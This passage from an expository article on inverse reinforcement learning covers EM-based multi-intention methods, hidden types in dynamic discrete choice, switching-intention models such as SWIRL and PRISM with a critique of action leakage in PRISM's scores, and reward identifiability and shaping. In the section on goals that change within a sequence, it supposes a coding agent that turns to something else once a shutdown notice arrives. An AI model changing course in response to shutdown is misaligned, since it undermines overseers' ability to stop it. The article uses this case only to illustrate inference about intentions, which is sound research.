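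Later work mostly changes how EM starts, how many clusters it uses and what form the reward takes. *LiMIIRL* starts EM by grouping the trajectories by their features before fitting any reward, and it found distinct driving styles in a large set of GPS records. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does not fix the number of intentions in advance. After each E-step it draws one label per trajectory from the responsibilities, and a draw may add a new intention. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) infers the tasks of a radar that switches between several. It starts with too many neural-network rewards and merges those that lead to similar behaviour. Comparing behaviour makes sense because two copies of one intention may have rewards that look quite different. According to *Offline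 Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), a dissertation that builds on the 2011 method, EM-based IRL has been confined to discrete states with few features. The dissertation adapts it to continuous states, for tutoring systems and hospitals whose records have hundreds of continuous features.

### Filling in what the observer did not see

EM is also used in IRL when there is one agent and one reward but part of each trajectory is missing. Bogert and colleagues split a complete trajectory into an observed part $Y$ and a hidden part $Z$. Their reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi_k$. They model behaviour with maximum-entropy IRL, which is closely related to soft optimality and makes the probability of a complete trajectory proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Fitting this model to complete data means adjusting the weights until the model's expected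 total of each feature equals the observed total.

With data missing, the observed totals are unknown, so the E-step replaces them with expectations under the current weights $\theta$:

$$\hat\phi_k=\sum_Y\tilde P(Y)\sum_Z P(Z|Y,\theta)\sum_{(s,a)\in Y\cup Z}\phi_k(s,a),$$

where $\tilde P(Y)$ is the fraction of trajectories whose observed part is $Y$. In the ball-sorting data, for instance, a slow grab might have an 80% chance of having been gentle, in which case it adds 0.8 to the total for gentle handling. The M-step then fits the weights to these totals as if they had been observed. The team restarts the algorithm from several random weights and keeps the solution with the highest entropy.

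In the drone-and-fugitive simulation, the fugitive crosses a three-by-four grid in runs of five steps, and each method is given up to 50 runs. When no trees hide the fugitive, EM gives the same results as ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, as expected. When some sectors are hidden, ordinary IRL that skips the missing steps keeps a clear error however many runs it uses, while EM's error falls to zero. EM also works when the hidden sectors differ from run to run, unlike either of the two rival methods.

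The error here is the value the fugitive would lose by following the learned policy instead of its own. Bogert and colleagues chose this measure because they count rewards that give the same optimal policy as equivalent. That suits a robot copying a skill, but a low error doesn't show that the learned reward is what the fugitive wanted.

The ball-sorting results show how much such rewards can differ. Each method learned a reward from one person sorting 24 balls, half of them soft clay, and a robot arm then did the sorting using that reward. A control method was given the grip the person had used.

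| Method | Correctly sorted | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, grip ignored | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Earlier method for hidden data | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| EM, grip inferred | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Control, grip known | 23 | 1 | 0 |

EM needed only four iterations to match the control, and the two rewards lead to the same choice of bin and grip for every type of ball, but their weights are very different. The control puts about 0.50 each on handling red clay and green clay gently, and 0.0002 or less on putting balls in the right bin. EM's reward puts 0.37 on handling red clay gently, 0.01 on handling green clay gently, and between 0.10 and 0.19 on each correct placement. Someone who took EM's weights as the person's actual priorities would conclude that handling green clay gently hardly mattered to them.

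Part of this gap arises because the robot always takes the best action. Only the ranking of actions matters, so a tiny reward for gentleness works as well as a large one. A soft-optimal agent's action frequencies would probably distinguish between these two rewards given enough data, but 24 balls provided little.

### Planning inside every M-step

Each M-step fits several rewards, and each fit involves many candidates, each of which requires solving the planning problem again. On the puddle grid, five clusters, ten EM iterations and (say) 100 gradient steps per fit require solving 5,000 planning problems. Solving them is quick with 25 squares, but with hundreds of thousands of states it can take too long for the method to be usable.

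Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace economists' standard approach to this problem back to John Rust's 1987 study of a bus fleet manager, who decides in each period whether to replace a bus's engine or keep running it. Rust solved the planning problem again for each candidate reward. In 1993, Hotz and Miller showed that one can often avoid this repeated planning by estimating values from the observed choices.

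The trick follows from the soft-optimal formula, which rearranges to $V(s)=Q(s,a)-\lambda\log\pi(a|s)$ for any action $a$. The value of a state is thus the value of one chosen action there, plus a correction that is larger the less often the agent takes that action. For buses, the convenient action is replacement. A new engine has the same future whatever the mileage of the old one, and if replacement also costs the same at every mileage, then $Q(s',\text{replace})$ is a constant. It cancels when we compare the two actions:

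$$Q(s,\text{keep})-Q(s,\text{replace})=r(s,\text{keep})-r(s,\text{replace})-\gamma\lambda\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'|s,\text{keep})-T(s'|s,\text{replace})\big]\log\pi(\text{replace}|s').$$

The last term now accounts for the whole future, and it contains only transition probabilities and the probability of replacement one period ahead. We can estimate both by counting. If the reward is linear in its weights, the rest of the fit is an ordinary logistic regression and requires no planning. This shortcut depends on what economists call finite dependence, which means that some sequence of later actions removes the effect of the first choice.

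If the buses are of two hidden types that wear differently, simple counting fails, because the replacement rate at each mileage is a blend of the two types' rates. Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*, solve this by putting the counting inside EM. An earlier version of the work, *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2007), sets out four steps for each iteration. The first two compute the responsibilities and the types' shares. The third refits the reward weights with the choice probabilities held fixed, and the fourth updates the choice probabilities, for which one option is a weighted count:

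$$\pi_k(a|s)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_t z_{ik}\,[\,s_{i,t}=s,\ a_{i,t}=a\,]}{\sum_i\sum_t z_{ik}\,[\,s_{i,t}=s\,]}.$$

This is the same as the letter count from motif discovery, with states in place of columns. Fitting the reward is now a separate step that takes the estimated policies as given. The method also allows the hidden type to change over time, in which case each time step has its own responsibilities.

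*Supplement to “Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity”* (2011) describes a test of the method on simulated buses of two hidden types. The simulation ran for 30 periods, but only the last 20 were used for estimation. By the first of those 20, a bus's mileage already depended on its type, so the types' shares were allowed to vary with the starting state. The authors report that the algorithms did well on both speed and precision. Their proof that the estimates converge to the truth assumes that the model is identified and applies only to the solution with the highest likelihood.

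The proof in the last section that EM never lowers the likelihood doesn't apply to this faster method. The proof assumes a fixed likelihood function, but here each iteration also changes the choice probabilities inside that function. Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, give a weaker guarantee for their own algorithm of this kind, EM-NPL(q). If it converges, it ends at a point where the likelihood is flat and the values and choice probabilities are consistent with each other. It is guaranteed to converge only if its starting point is good enough and the model meets a further condition.

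EM-NPL(q) doesn't need finite dependence. It evaluates the current policy numerically but stops the solver after $q$ steps, often as few as four. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of following a given policy is the sum of the discounted feature totals it accumulates, with the same weights. The totals don't depend on the weights, so one calculation per type can be reused for every candidate reward in that M-step. For such rewards, stopping early doesn't change the final estimate, because the algorithm converges only when another $q$ steps would leave the totals unchanged, and that happens only at the exact solution.

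In a simulation with 5,000 firms, three hidden types and 15,552 states, the version with four solver steps took 3.1 seconds on average. Running the solver to the end each time took 4.1 seconds, and solving the full planning problem for each candidate by Newton's method took 31 seconds. All three were equally accurate. For states that are continuous or too numerous to list, Adusumilli and Eckardt instead approximate the values directly from observed transitions, using a reinforcement learning technique. They combine this with EM for hidden types that stay fixed.

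### What happens when hidden types are ignored

Chen and colleagues applied EM-NPL(q) to 75,559 cola purchases by London households between 2015 and 2019. Each household chooses among seven products. Its reward depends on its taste for each product, the price, and a habit bonus for buying the same product as last time. The prices and the previous purchase define 546,875 states. Fitting ten hidden types took about five minutes.

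Households repeated their previous choice on 71% of trips. They may do so from habit, or because some prefer Coca-Cola and others Pepsi. A model with a single type cannot represent stable differences in taste, so it will generally attribute the resulting repetition to habit. The same effect appears in the four toy trajectories, where 10 of the 12 consecutive pairs of actions are repeats. An observer who assumed a single agent would infer a reward for repetition, although neither type in the two-type model has one.

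The mistake also affects predictions about prices, because a household with strong habits hardly reacts to them. In the low-income group, the one-type model predicts that a permanent 1% rise in the price of regular Coca-Cola cuts its long-run share by 0.91%, while the five-type model predicts a cut of 1.93%. For regular Pepsi, the predictions are 0.59% and 2.85%. Across all products and income groups, ignoring hidden types understated these responses by up to about 85%. It also understated the welfare cost of a tax of 25 pence per litre on the two sugary colas by up to about 90%. For low-income households, the five-type model estimates that cost at £5.98, about ten times the one-type estimate, and a single type, roughly a quarter of the group, bears 95% of it.

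No one knows the households' true rewards, so these figures only compare models with each other. The team chose five types because the price responses mostly stopped changing at about that number, although the estimated cost of the tax kept fluctuating as they added more. An earlier study of the similar British levy of 2018 estimated its average cost to consumers at £4.94, which is at least of the same order of magnitude.

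The cola study can express its results in pounds because price is one of the features. A change in reward and the weight on price are in the same arbitrary units, so dividing the first by the second cancels the unknown temperature. Logs of an AI agent's actions seldom include a price, but the same division works with any feature whose worth to the agent is known independently.

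## Can it follow an agent whose goal changes within a sequence?

In the cola study, each household keeps the same tastes for all five years. But an agent's goal can change partway through a trajectory. A mouse may look for water, drink, and then head home. A coding agent may work on its task until a shutdown notice arrives and then turn to something else. One label for the whole trajectory can't describe either case, so each step needs its own label.

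The hidden-intention MDP models an agent whose goal changes within a sequence. It has $K$ reward functions, and a latent label $z_t$ selects the one the agent follows at each step $t$. The agent then draws its action from $\pi_{z_t}(a|s_t)$, the soft-optimal policy for that reward or a similar policy. EM has to estimate the labels, the rewards, and the rule by which the labels change.

Suppose an agent has one state, two actions and two possible intentions. Under the first intention it picks A with probability 0.9, and under the second it picks B with probability 0.9. The agent does AAAABBBB. If it keeps one intention for all eight steps, the sequence has probability $0.9^4\times0.1^4\approx0.00007$, far below the 0.004 from coin-flipping. If the intention can change between steps with probability 0.1, the path that switches once, in the middle, contributes $0.5\times0.9^6\times0.1\times0.9^8\approx0.011$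 on its own.

The M-step changes less. When fitting each reward, it now weights every step, rather than every trajectory, by its responsibility. All the methods below plan separately for each intention, as though the agent would keep it forever. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, justify this with the example of a taxi driver whose intention depends on traffic speed. The driver learns the speed only on the road, and so can't plan around it. An agent that foresees its next goal would break this assumption. Given two equally good water ports, a mouse that means to go home after drinking would choose the one nearer home, and the fit would wrongly give that port a higher water reward.

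### Four rules for switching

The simplest rule is a first-order Markov chain, in which the next intention depends only on the current one. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) use this rule in hierarchical inverse Q-learning, the method they present in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*. The E-step is Baum-Welch with action probabilities in place of letter probabilities, and its computation grows as $nK^2$ for a trajectory of $n$ steps and $K$ intentions. For a given intention, the chance of switching is the same in every state and at every step. The chain therefore can't represent satiation, which makes a mouse that has just drunk more likely to lose interest in water than one still heading to the port, or fatigue, which makes an intention more likely to end the longer it has lasted.

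Nguyen and colleagues had already let the switch depend on the current state. Their E-step is also a forward and a backward pass, at the same cost. Estimating a separate switching table for every state multiplies the work by the number of states, though, and provides no estimate for states the agent never visited. Where features $\varphi(s)$ of the state are available, they use a logistic formula instead:

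$$P(z_t=k'\,|\,z_{t-1}=k,\,s_t)=\frac{e^{\omega_{kk'}\cdot\varphi(s_t)}}{1+\sum_{j}e^{\omega_{kj}\cdot\varphi(s_t)}},$$

where $\omega$ are weights to be fitted, $j$ runs over all intentions but one, and the remaining intention gets whatever probability is left over. In one simulated grid, an agent on its way to a destination gave up with probability 0.27 at each barrier. The team removed every trajectory that visited one of the barriers, and the fitted rule still came close to the true switching probabilities there.

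They also fitted two rewards to 59 taxi trips between the same two places in Singapore, with switches between the rewards depending on the taxi's speed. One reward favoured driving straight to the destination and the other favoured a detour along particular roads. Drivers on the detour tended to keep that intention at low speed and drop it at high speed. EM with one reward per trip found only direct driving. This design has no memory, so given the current intention, it models a third visit to a place the same way as the first.

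Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, present SWIRL, a method in which the reward and the policy within each intention depend on the last $L$ states. The switch between intentions still depends on the current state, not on this history. They added the history because a port that gives water once per visit rewards arriving but not staying, and a reward based only on the current location can't express that.

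SWIRL's E-step again uses the forward-backward algorithm, which takes time proportional to $nK^2$, but planning takes much more computation because SWIRL treats the last $L$ locations as one state. With 127 locations and $L=2$ there are 16,129 pairs, although most of them can never occur in a maze. Ke and colleagues report run times on a graphics processor of 15 to 30 minutes for $L=2$, and two to three hours for $L=4$ on the maze data. Anything earlier than the last $L$ locations can affect behaviour only through the current intention.

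The most recent design drops the chain altogether. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the trajectory from step to step and outputs a weight $f_{t,k}$ for each intention. The E-step of the method, PRISM, is then a single line:

$$P(z_t=k\,|\,\text{trajectory})=\frac{f_{t,k}\,\pi_k(a_t|s_t)}{\sum_j f_{t,j}\,\pi_j(a_t|s_t)}.$$

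The labels at different steps are independent given the network's outputs, so there are no paths to sum over and the amount of computation falls to $nK$. In principle, the network can learn to count barriers or track the time since the last drink without anyone choosing a window.

The tradeoff is that the recurrent version of PRISM has no backward pass, so later steps can't revise an earlier label the way the second G did in the DNA example. Because PRISM treats steps independently, it also can't represent that ten ambiguous steps at the start of a walk may have been either all water-seeking or all homing. It can only give each step its own odds.

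### Ten mice in a maze

Researchers have compared the newer methods on one set of recordings, in which ten water-restricted mice explored a 127-node labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. A port at the end of one branch gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

Zhu and colleagues worked with 200 short stretches of mouse behaviour that earlier researchers had aligned to reduce variability. They settled on two intentions: "thirsty", in which the mouse heads for the port, and "tired", in which it returns to the entrance and stays. "Thirsty" dominates early in a stretch and "tired" later. The method predicted held-out moves better than one in which the reward drifts smoothly. However, the team ran it from ten starting points and kept the run with the highest likelihood on the test set, which makes the result look better than it should.

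Ke and colleagues cut the raw recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and found three intentions: water, home and explore. They did not give the program the location of the water port or the entrance. With state-dependent switching and $L=2$, visits to the port consistently fell near the end of a water segment. Simpler versions produced many rapid switches and water segments with no visit to the port. The match between port visits and the ends of water segments is good evidence for the segmentation, because the labels could easily have failed to line up with drinking.

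The maps' names are a little simpler than the fitted rewards. After scaling to a range of 0 to 1, the "explore" map gives 1.0 for leaving the port and 0.4 for staying there, which makes sense for a mouse that has just drunk. But it also gives 0.7 for arriving at the port from elsewhere, so it partly rewards seeking water.

Sheng and colleagues also fitted three intentions to the same 238 trajectories, and these match SWIRL's. PRISM's held-out log-likelihood per step was -0.65, against -0.73 for SWIRL, which means PRISM typically assigned the mouse's actual move a probability of 0.52, compared with SWIRL's 0.48. PRISM with a single intention scored -0.87, a probability of 0.42.

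### The network receives the action it is scored on

The two scores measure different things. Ke and colleagues compute theirs from the forward pass, so the probability of each action depends only on what came before it. In PRISM's maze experiment, the network's input at step $t$ is the pair $(s_t,a_t)$, so it weights the intentions using the action they are supposed to predict. Sheng and colleagues give no formula for the test score, but the natural one is the logarithm of $\sum_k f_{t,k}\,\pi_k(a_t|s_t)$. That sum isn't a predicted probability, because $a_t$ is an input to $f$.

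Suppose the agent in the toy example has no intentions and flips a fair coin at every step. A predictor that doesn't see the action in advance can't average better than $\log 0.5=-0.69$. A network that receives the action can put all its weight on the first intention when the action is A and on the second when it is B, which scores $\log 0.9=-0.11$. The "probabilities" of A and B then add up to 1.8 instead of 1. Further EM iterations would sharpen the two policies until the score reached its maximum of 0 and each "intention" simply corresponded to one action. Testing on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the network receives the held-out actions too.

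It isn't clear how much of the 0.08 gap in the maze comes from this leak. Sheng and colleagues penalised changes in the network's output from one step to the next, which limits how closely the output can follow each action. A Transformer version with the same inputs scored -0.87, no better than a single intention, so access to the action doesn't guarantee a high score. They also report a comparable likelihood in preliminary experiments with a variant whose switches depend only on the previous intention and observation. If that result holds, the leak matters little in the maze. Rerunning PRISM with each action delayed by one step would settle the question.

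The problem looks much worse in the robot experiment. BridgeData V2 is a collection of recordings of a robot arm moving objects. Sheng and colleagues turned each video frame into one of 2,048 state codes and each movement into one of 32 action codes. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling, with boundaries that looked sensible across different objects and scenes. They describe this as the first application of multi-intention IRL to a large robotic dataset. The test score kept rising with the number of intentions:

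| Intentions $K$ | Test log-likelihood | Gain over one intention | $\log K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2.52 | – | 0 |
| 2 | -1.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | -1.43 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | -1.17 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | -0.97 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | -0.82 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

The last column shows the gain that would come from sorting the actions available in each state into $K$ equally common groups and telling the predictor which group the next action belongs to. The actual gains are close to these values. Real intentions could produce the same numbers, but only if the past revealed the current intention almost perfectly and different intentions almost never used the same action code in the same state. The paper's main text doesn't make clear whether the robot version receives the action, since it allows for other inputs with images. But its appendix describes embedding both state and action at every step,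 and this experiment used no smoothness penalty. In the maze, three intentions gain only 0.22, far below $\log 3$.

If the network did sort actions, "grasping", which the team identifies by the closing gripper, may be little more than a label for the command to close it. The segments could still help divide demonstrations into parts. Sheng and colleagues think their results suggest that both biological and artificial agents switch between discrete goals, but people were steering the arm in these recordings. Reaching, grasping and carrying are also steps towards one goal, such as putting a pot on a stove, and an agent rewarded only for the final position would need to do all three.

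### Simulations where the truth is known

Sheng and colleagues built a gridworld to defeat the Markov chain. On a five-by-five grid, an agent either heads for the far corner or gives up and returns to the start. Every barrier it meets adds one to a hidden frustration counter $c$, and the chance of switching is $0.15c$, up to a limit of 0.9. A switch resets the counter. The team generated 1,024 trajectories and measured how far the state values of each fitted policy were from those of the true policy, judged by the true reward. Lower is better:

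| Method | Error, heading for the corner | Error, giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two intentions | 2.40 ± 0.37 | 5.60 ± 0.45 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, two intentions | 2.51 ± 0.13 | 6.12 ± 0.38 |
| One reward, same solver | 2.06 ± 0.02 | 6.74 ± 0.00 |

According to the paper's text, PRISM has the lowest error under both intentions, but in these figures the single reward has a lower error on the first. One likely reason is that the blended policy resembles the goal-seeking one, as Zhu and colleagues found in a similar gridworld. PRISM beats the Markov chain by no more than the variation between data folds on the first intention, and by only slightly more than that on the second, even though the chain can't represent the counter. PRISM also has the highest likelihood here, but this is weak evidence because its inputs include the action and it has no smoothness penalty. In an example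 trajectory, its labels correctly switch after repeated barriers.

Ke and colleagues simulated an agent that alternates between going home and visiting a water port that rewards it once per visit. The agent's chance of switching goals depends on its location. Both versions of SWIRL with state-dependent switching recovered the segments accurately, but only the version with $L=2$ also recovered the rewards. The version with $L=1$ assigned the wrong rewards to the segments because its rewards couldn't depend on the previous location. With real mice, there would have been no true reward maps to reveal this error. The test was lenient even for the $L=2$ version, since the team scored reward maps by correlation, which isn't affected by their level or scale.

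### Why prediction says little about the reward maps

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning and PRISM share a reward solver, and it shows why their likelihoods can't vouch for their rewards. The solver takes an intention's policy, estimated by counting, and finds rewards that satisfy, for every pair of actions $a$ and $b$ in a state,

$$r(s,a)-r(s,b)=\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(b|s)}-\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'|s,a)-T(s'|s,b)\big]\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

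The $\max$ appears because these two methods apply the exponential rule to ordinary optimal values, as in Skalse and Abate's Boltzmann-rational agent. Only differences between actions in the same state enter the equations, so the level of reward in each state is arbitrary, as long as the rewards in the states leading to it compensate. A least-squares solver that returns the smallest solution makes the rewards in each state average zero by convention, so that average is not a finding about the mouse.

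Because this reward can be any function of state and action, it again contains no information beyond the policy. The likelihood therefore tests only the policies and the switching rule. The intentions' names are also based on the policies. To show what its three maze intentions are, the PRISM paper plots each policy's preferred move at each node and the strength of that preference. PRISM's past-only variant had a comparable likelihood but less interpretable reward maps, which also shows that the likelihood does not test the rewards.

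SWIRL's maze rewards depend on locations, not actions, so planning restricts which policies it can fit, and good prediction is somewhat stronger evidence as a result. Even so, the versions with $L=3$ and $L=4$ predicted better than the one with $L=2$ but divided the trajectories in almost the same way.

A referee raised this objection in NIPS's published reviews of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, noting that the paper evaluated its algorithm by the same likelihood the algorithm maximises. The referee asked for the value of the resulting policy instead. The authors replied that this would require the true rewards, which real datasets often lack. The paper also averaged the likelihood over all the trajectories, including those used for fitting.

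The referee also questioned whether switching was needed at all. The gridworlds described each square by two or three features, and with richer features a single reward might have explained everything. Nguyen and colleagues agreed that this is sometimes so. In the maze, for example, the state could include the time since the last drink. One fixed reward for drinking when thirsty could then make a mouse go to the port and leave again, and the "intention" would stand for a variable the observer had left out of the state. Both accounts may predict the same walks, even though the mouse has a single goal in one and two or more in the other.

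When a language model's state is the whole transcript, the state includes everything visible. A single reward on transcripts can therefore reproduce any change in behaviour that the text triggers, including a change after a shutdown notice. Separate intentions are informative only if each one's reward must be simple, for instance a weighted sum of a few features.

In one experiment, Ke and colleagues compared the rewards SWIRL inferred with dopamine measurements, as well as testing its predictions of behaviour. They used 159 recordings of mice wandering in an empty arena, where another group had also measured dopamine in part of the brain. The states were short behaviours such as sniffing, grooming and pausing, and the fit used five intentions. SWIRL predicted held-out behaviour better than hidden Markov models that learn only policies. For two of the five intentions, the inferred rewards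 correlated with the average dopamine fluctuations at 0.40 and 0.48. These correlations are modest, and dopamine is an imperfect measure of what a mouse finds rewarding, but a policy fitted to the same recordings would have given no rewards to compare with dopamine.

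## Which different rewards produce exactly the same behaviour?

The dopamine measurements were evidence from outside the behaviour. To see how much we can learn about the reward from behaviour alone, suppose we know an agent's policy exactly, as if from unlimited data. Suppose too that the agent is soft-optimal and that we know its temperature $\lambda$, its discount factor $\gamma$ and the transition probabilities, so only the reward is unknown.

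The soft-optimal formula says that $\lambda\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Writing out $Q$ and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

We could compute the reward if we knew $V$, the long-run value of each state to the agent, but $V$ depends on the reward we are looking for.

Cao and colleagues proved that any function $v$ of the state can take the place of $V$. Put $v$ into the formula, call the resulting reward $r_v$, and try $v$ as a solution of the soft Bellman equation for $r_v$. The terms in $v(s')$ cancel, which leaves $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)$. The softened maximum is then

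$$\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}=v(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a|s)=v(s),$$

because the action probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ solves the equation. It is the only solution, because each application of the soft Bellman equation shrinks the gap between two candidate solutions by a factor of at least $\gamma$, as Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows. The agent with reward $r_v$ therefore has value function $v$ and policy $\pi$. The first formula also shows that every reward with this policy has this form, so the list is complete. Kang traces the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions.

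With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy contains only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves one undetermined number per state. On a five-by-five grid with four actions, unlimited data determine 75 of the reward's 100 numbers and leave 25 undetermined.

Taking $v=0$ gives the reward $\lambda\log\pi$, which lets the M-step skip planning. A device that picks its actions from a table of random numbers is soft-optimal for such a reward, so a perfect fit with an unrestricted reward isn't evidence that an agent is optimising anything. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that if the agent doesn't choose actions the way the model assumes, the fitted reward is still well defined but may not be the agent's own.

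### Being in a place and getting there

Any two rewards on the list differ by a term that depends only on a function of the state. This is potential shaping:

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is called the potential. The idea comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Designers often give a learning agent extra rewards to guide it, for instance for getting closer to a goal, and some of these extras had led to well-known bugs. Ng and colleagues showed that extras built from a potential never change which policies are optimal. Any other kind can, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, unless one assumes more about the environment.

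Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged because the added rewards cancel along a trajectory. Each step adds the discounted potential of the next state, and the following step subtracts it. Over an infinite trajectory, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and the agent's actions cannot affect this total.

Take an environment with two states and two actions, "stay" and "move", with $\gamma=0.9$. The agent gets a reward of 1 for staying in state 2 and nothing for anything else. We can shape this reward with a potential of 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2:

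| Choice | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Stay in 2 | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Move from 2 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

At temperature 1, the values of the two states are 10.94 and 11.70 under the original reward, and 10.94 and 1.70 under the shaped one. The gaps between actions are the same under both rewards: in state 1, moving is better than staying by 0.69, and in state 2, staying is better than moving by 1.69. Both agents therefore move out of state 1 67% of the time and stay in state 2 84% of the time. They behave identically even though the original reward is positive for being in state 2, while the shaped one is positive for getting there, zero for being there and negative for leaving.

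The two rewards can lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose that "move" stops working in state 1, so that the agent stays there whatever it does. The first agent, which has the original reward, now earns nothing from either action, so it picks each half the time. The second agent still gets 9 for choosing "move", so it chooses "move" 99.99% of the time.

This prediction assumes that the 9 is for choosing "move". If it is for arriving in state 2, a failed attempt earns nothing and the second agent is indifferent too. As long as "move" always works, choosing it always leads to state 2, so we can't tell from the original behaviour whether the agent values the choice or the arrival. Ng and colleagues attached rewards to whole transitions, including the next state, and Cao and colleagues point out that this kind of shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment.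 When the reward depends only on the state and the action, the shaping term contains an average over the old transition probabilities, so it no longer cancels once those probabilities change.

### The unit of reward

If we don't know the temperature either, we can't determine the scale of the reward, because multiplying both by the same factor leaves the policy unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove that assuming the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies is still correct.

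*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the scale of a reward as a choice of units, since an agent should behave the same whether its reward is in dollars or cents. It treats adding a constant to every reward the same way, and this is a case of shaping with the same potential in every state. The argument about scale holds for agents that always take the best action. But doubling a soft-optimal agent's rewards without changing its temperature makes it less random, because its behaviour depends on the size of the rewards relative to the temperature.

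We can predict what the same agent will do elsewhere at the same temperature from the ratio of reward to temperature, without knowing the unit of reward. We need the unit to compare how much two agents want something, as with the averaged driver rewards.

### What other data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of several kinds. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state. In the table, a noisy comparison is a choice between two trajectories. The one with more total reward is chosen more often, following the same exponential rule as in soft optimality, with a known temperature. A fragment is any stretch of a trajectory.

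| Unlimited data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its outcomes |
| Set of all optimal policies | The same, and how much worse the other actions are |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing, for transitions that can happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and rewards the agent can never reach |
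| Exact comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the same, and the scale |
| Exact comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |

The reward for choosing "move" and the reward for arriving in state 2 differed in how they divided reward among outcomes. If an action can lead to several states, raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another leaves behaviour unchanged as long as the average reward stays the same. Outcomes that never occur can have any reward.

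An agent that always takes the best action reveals much less about its reward than a soft-optimal one. In the two-state example, the optimal policy is to go to state 2 and stay there. It remains optimal if the reward for staying in state 1 is anything below 0.9 and the reward for leaving state 2 is anything below 1.9, including −1,000. A soft-optimal agent sometimes takes the worse action, and how often it does so shows how much worse that action is.

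Comparisons can separate the two rewards that behaviour could not. Suppose a judge chooses between one step of staying in state 2 and one step of moving there from state 1. At temperature 1, a judge with the original reward picks staying 73% of the time, while one with the shaped reward picks moving 99.99% of the time. If both options are whole trajectories from the same starting state, shaping changes both totals by the same amount, so the comparison no longer separates the rewards. Noisy comparisons reveal more than exact ones because how often the judge errs shows the size of the difference, while exact comparisons give only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Inferring the agent's reward this way also assumes that the judge's answers and the agent's actions come from the same reward, which would need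 checking for an AI system.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and colleagues also define ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer. For example, if we want to find the best policy in the environment where we watched the agent, ambiguity among the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy is harmless, because they all rank all policies in the same way.

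*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves the stronger result that the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every reward that fits, so the agent's log-probabilities can serve as the reward. We can check this by starting in state 2 and comparing staying there for ever with leaving at once and then staying in state 1 for ever.

| Reward | Stay in 2 | Leave, then stay in 1 | Difference |
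|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Shaped | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Log-probabilities | −1.70 | −11.70 | 10 |

Someone who wants a robot to do the same job in the same place needs nothing more than this.

The guarantee fails if the robot discounts differently from the agent. Shaping the original reward with a potential of 100 in state 2, instead of 10, gives 90 for moving there, −9 for staying and −100 for leaving. A robot that plans exactly with $\gamma=0.9$ goes to state 2 and stays. With $\gamma=0.99$, staying for ever gives a total discounted reward of −900 and leaving gives −100, so the robot leaves and never comes back. Under the original reward, it would stay in state 2 with either discount factor.

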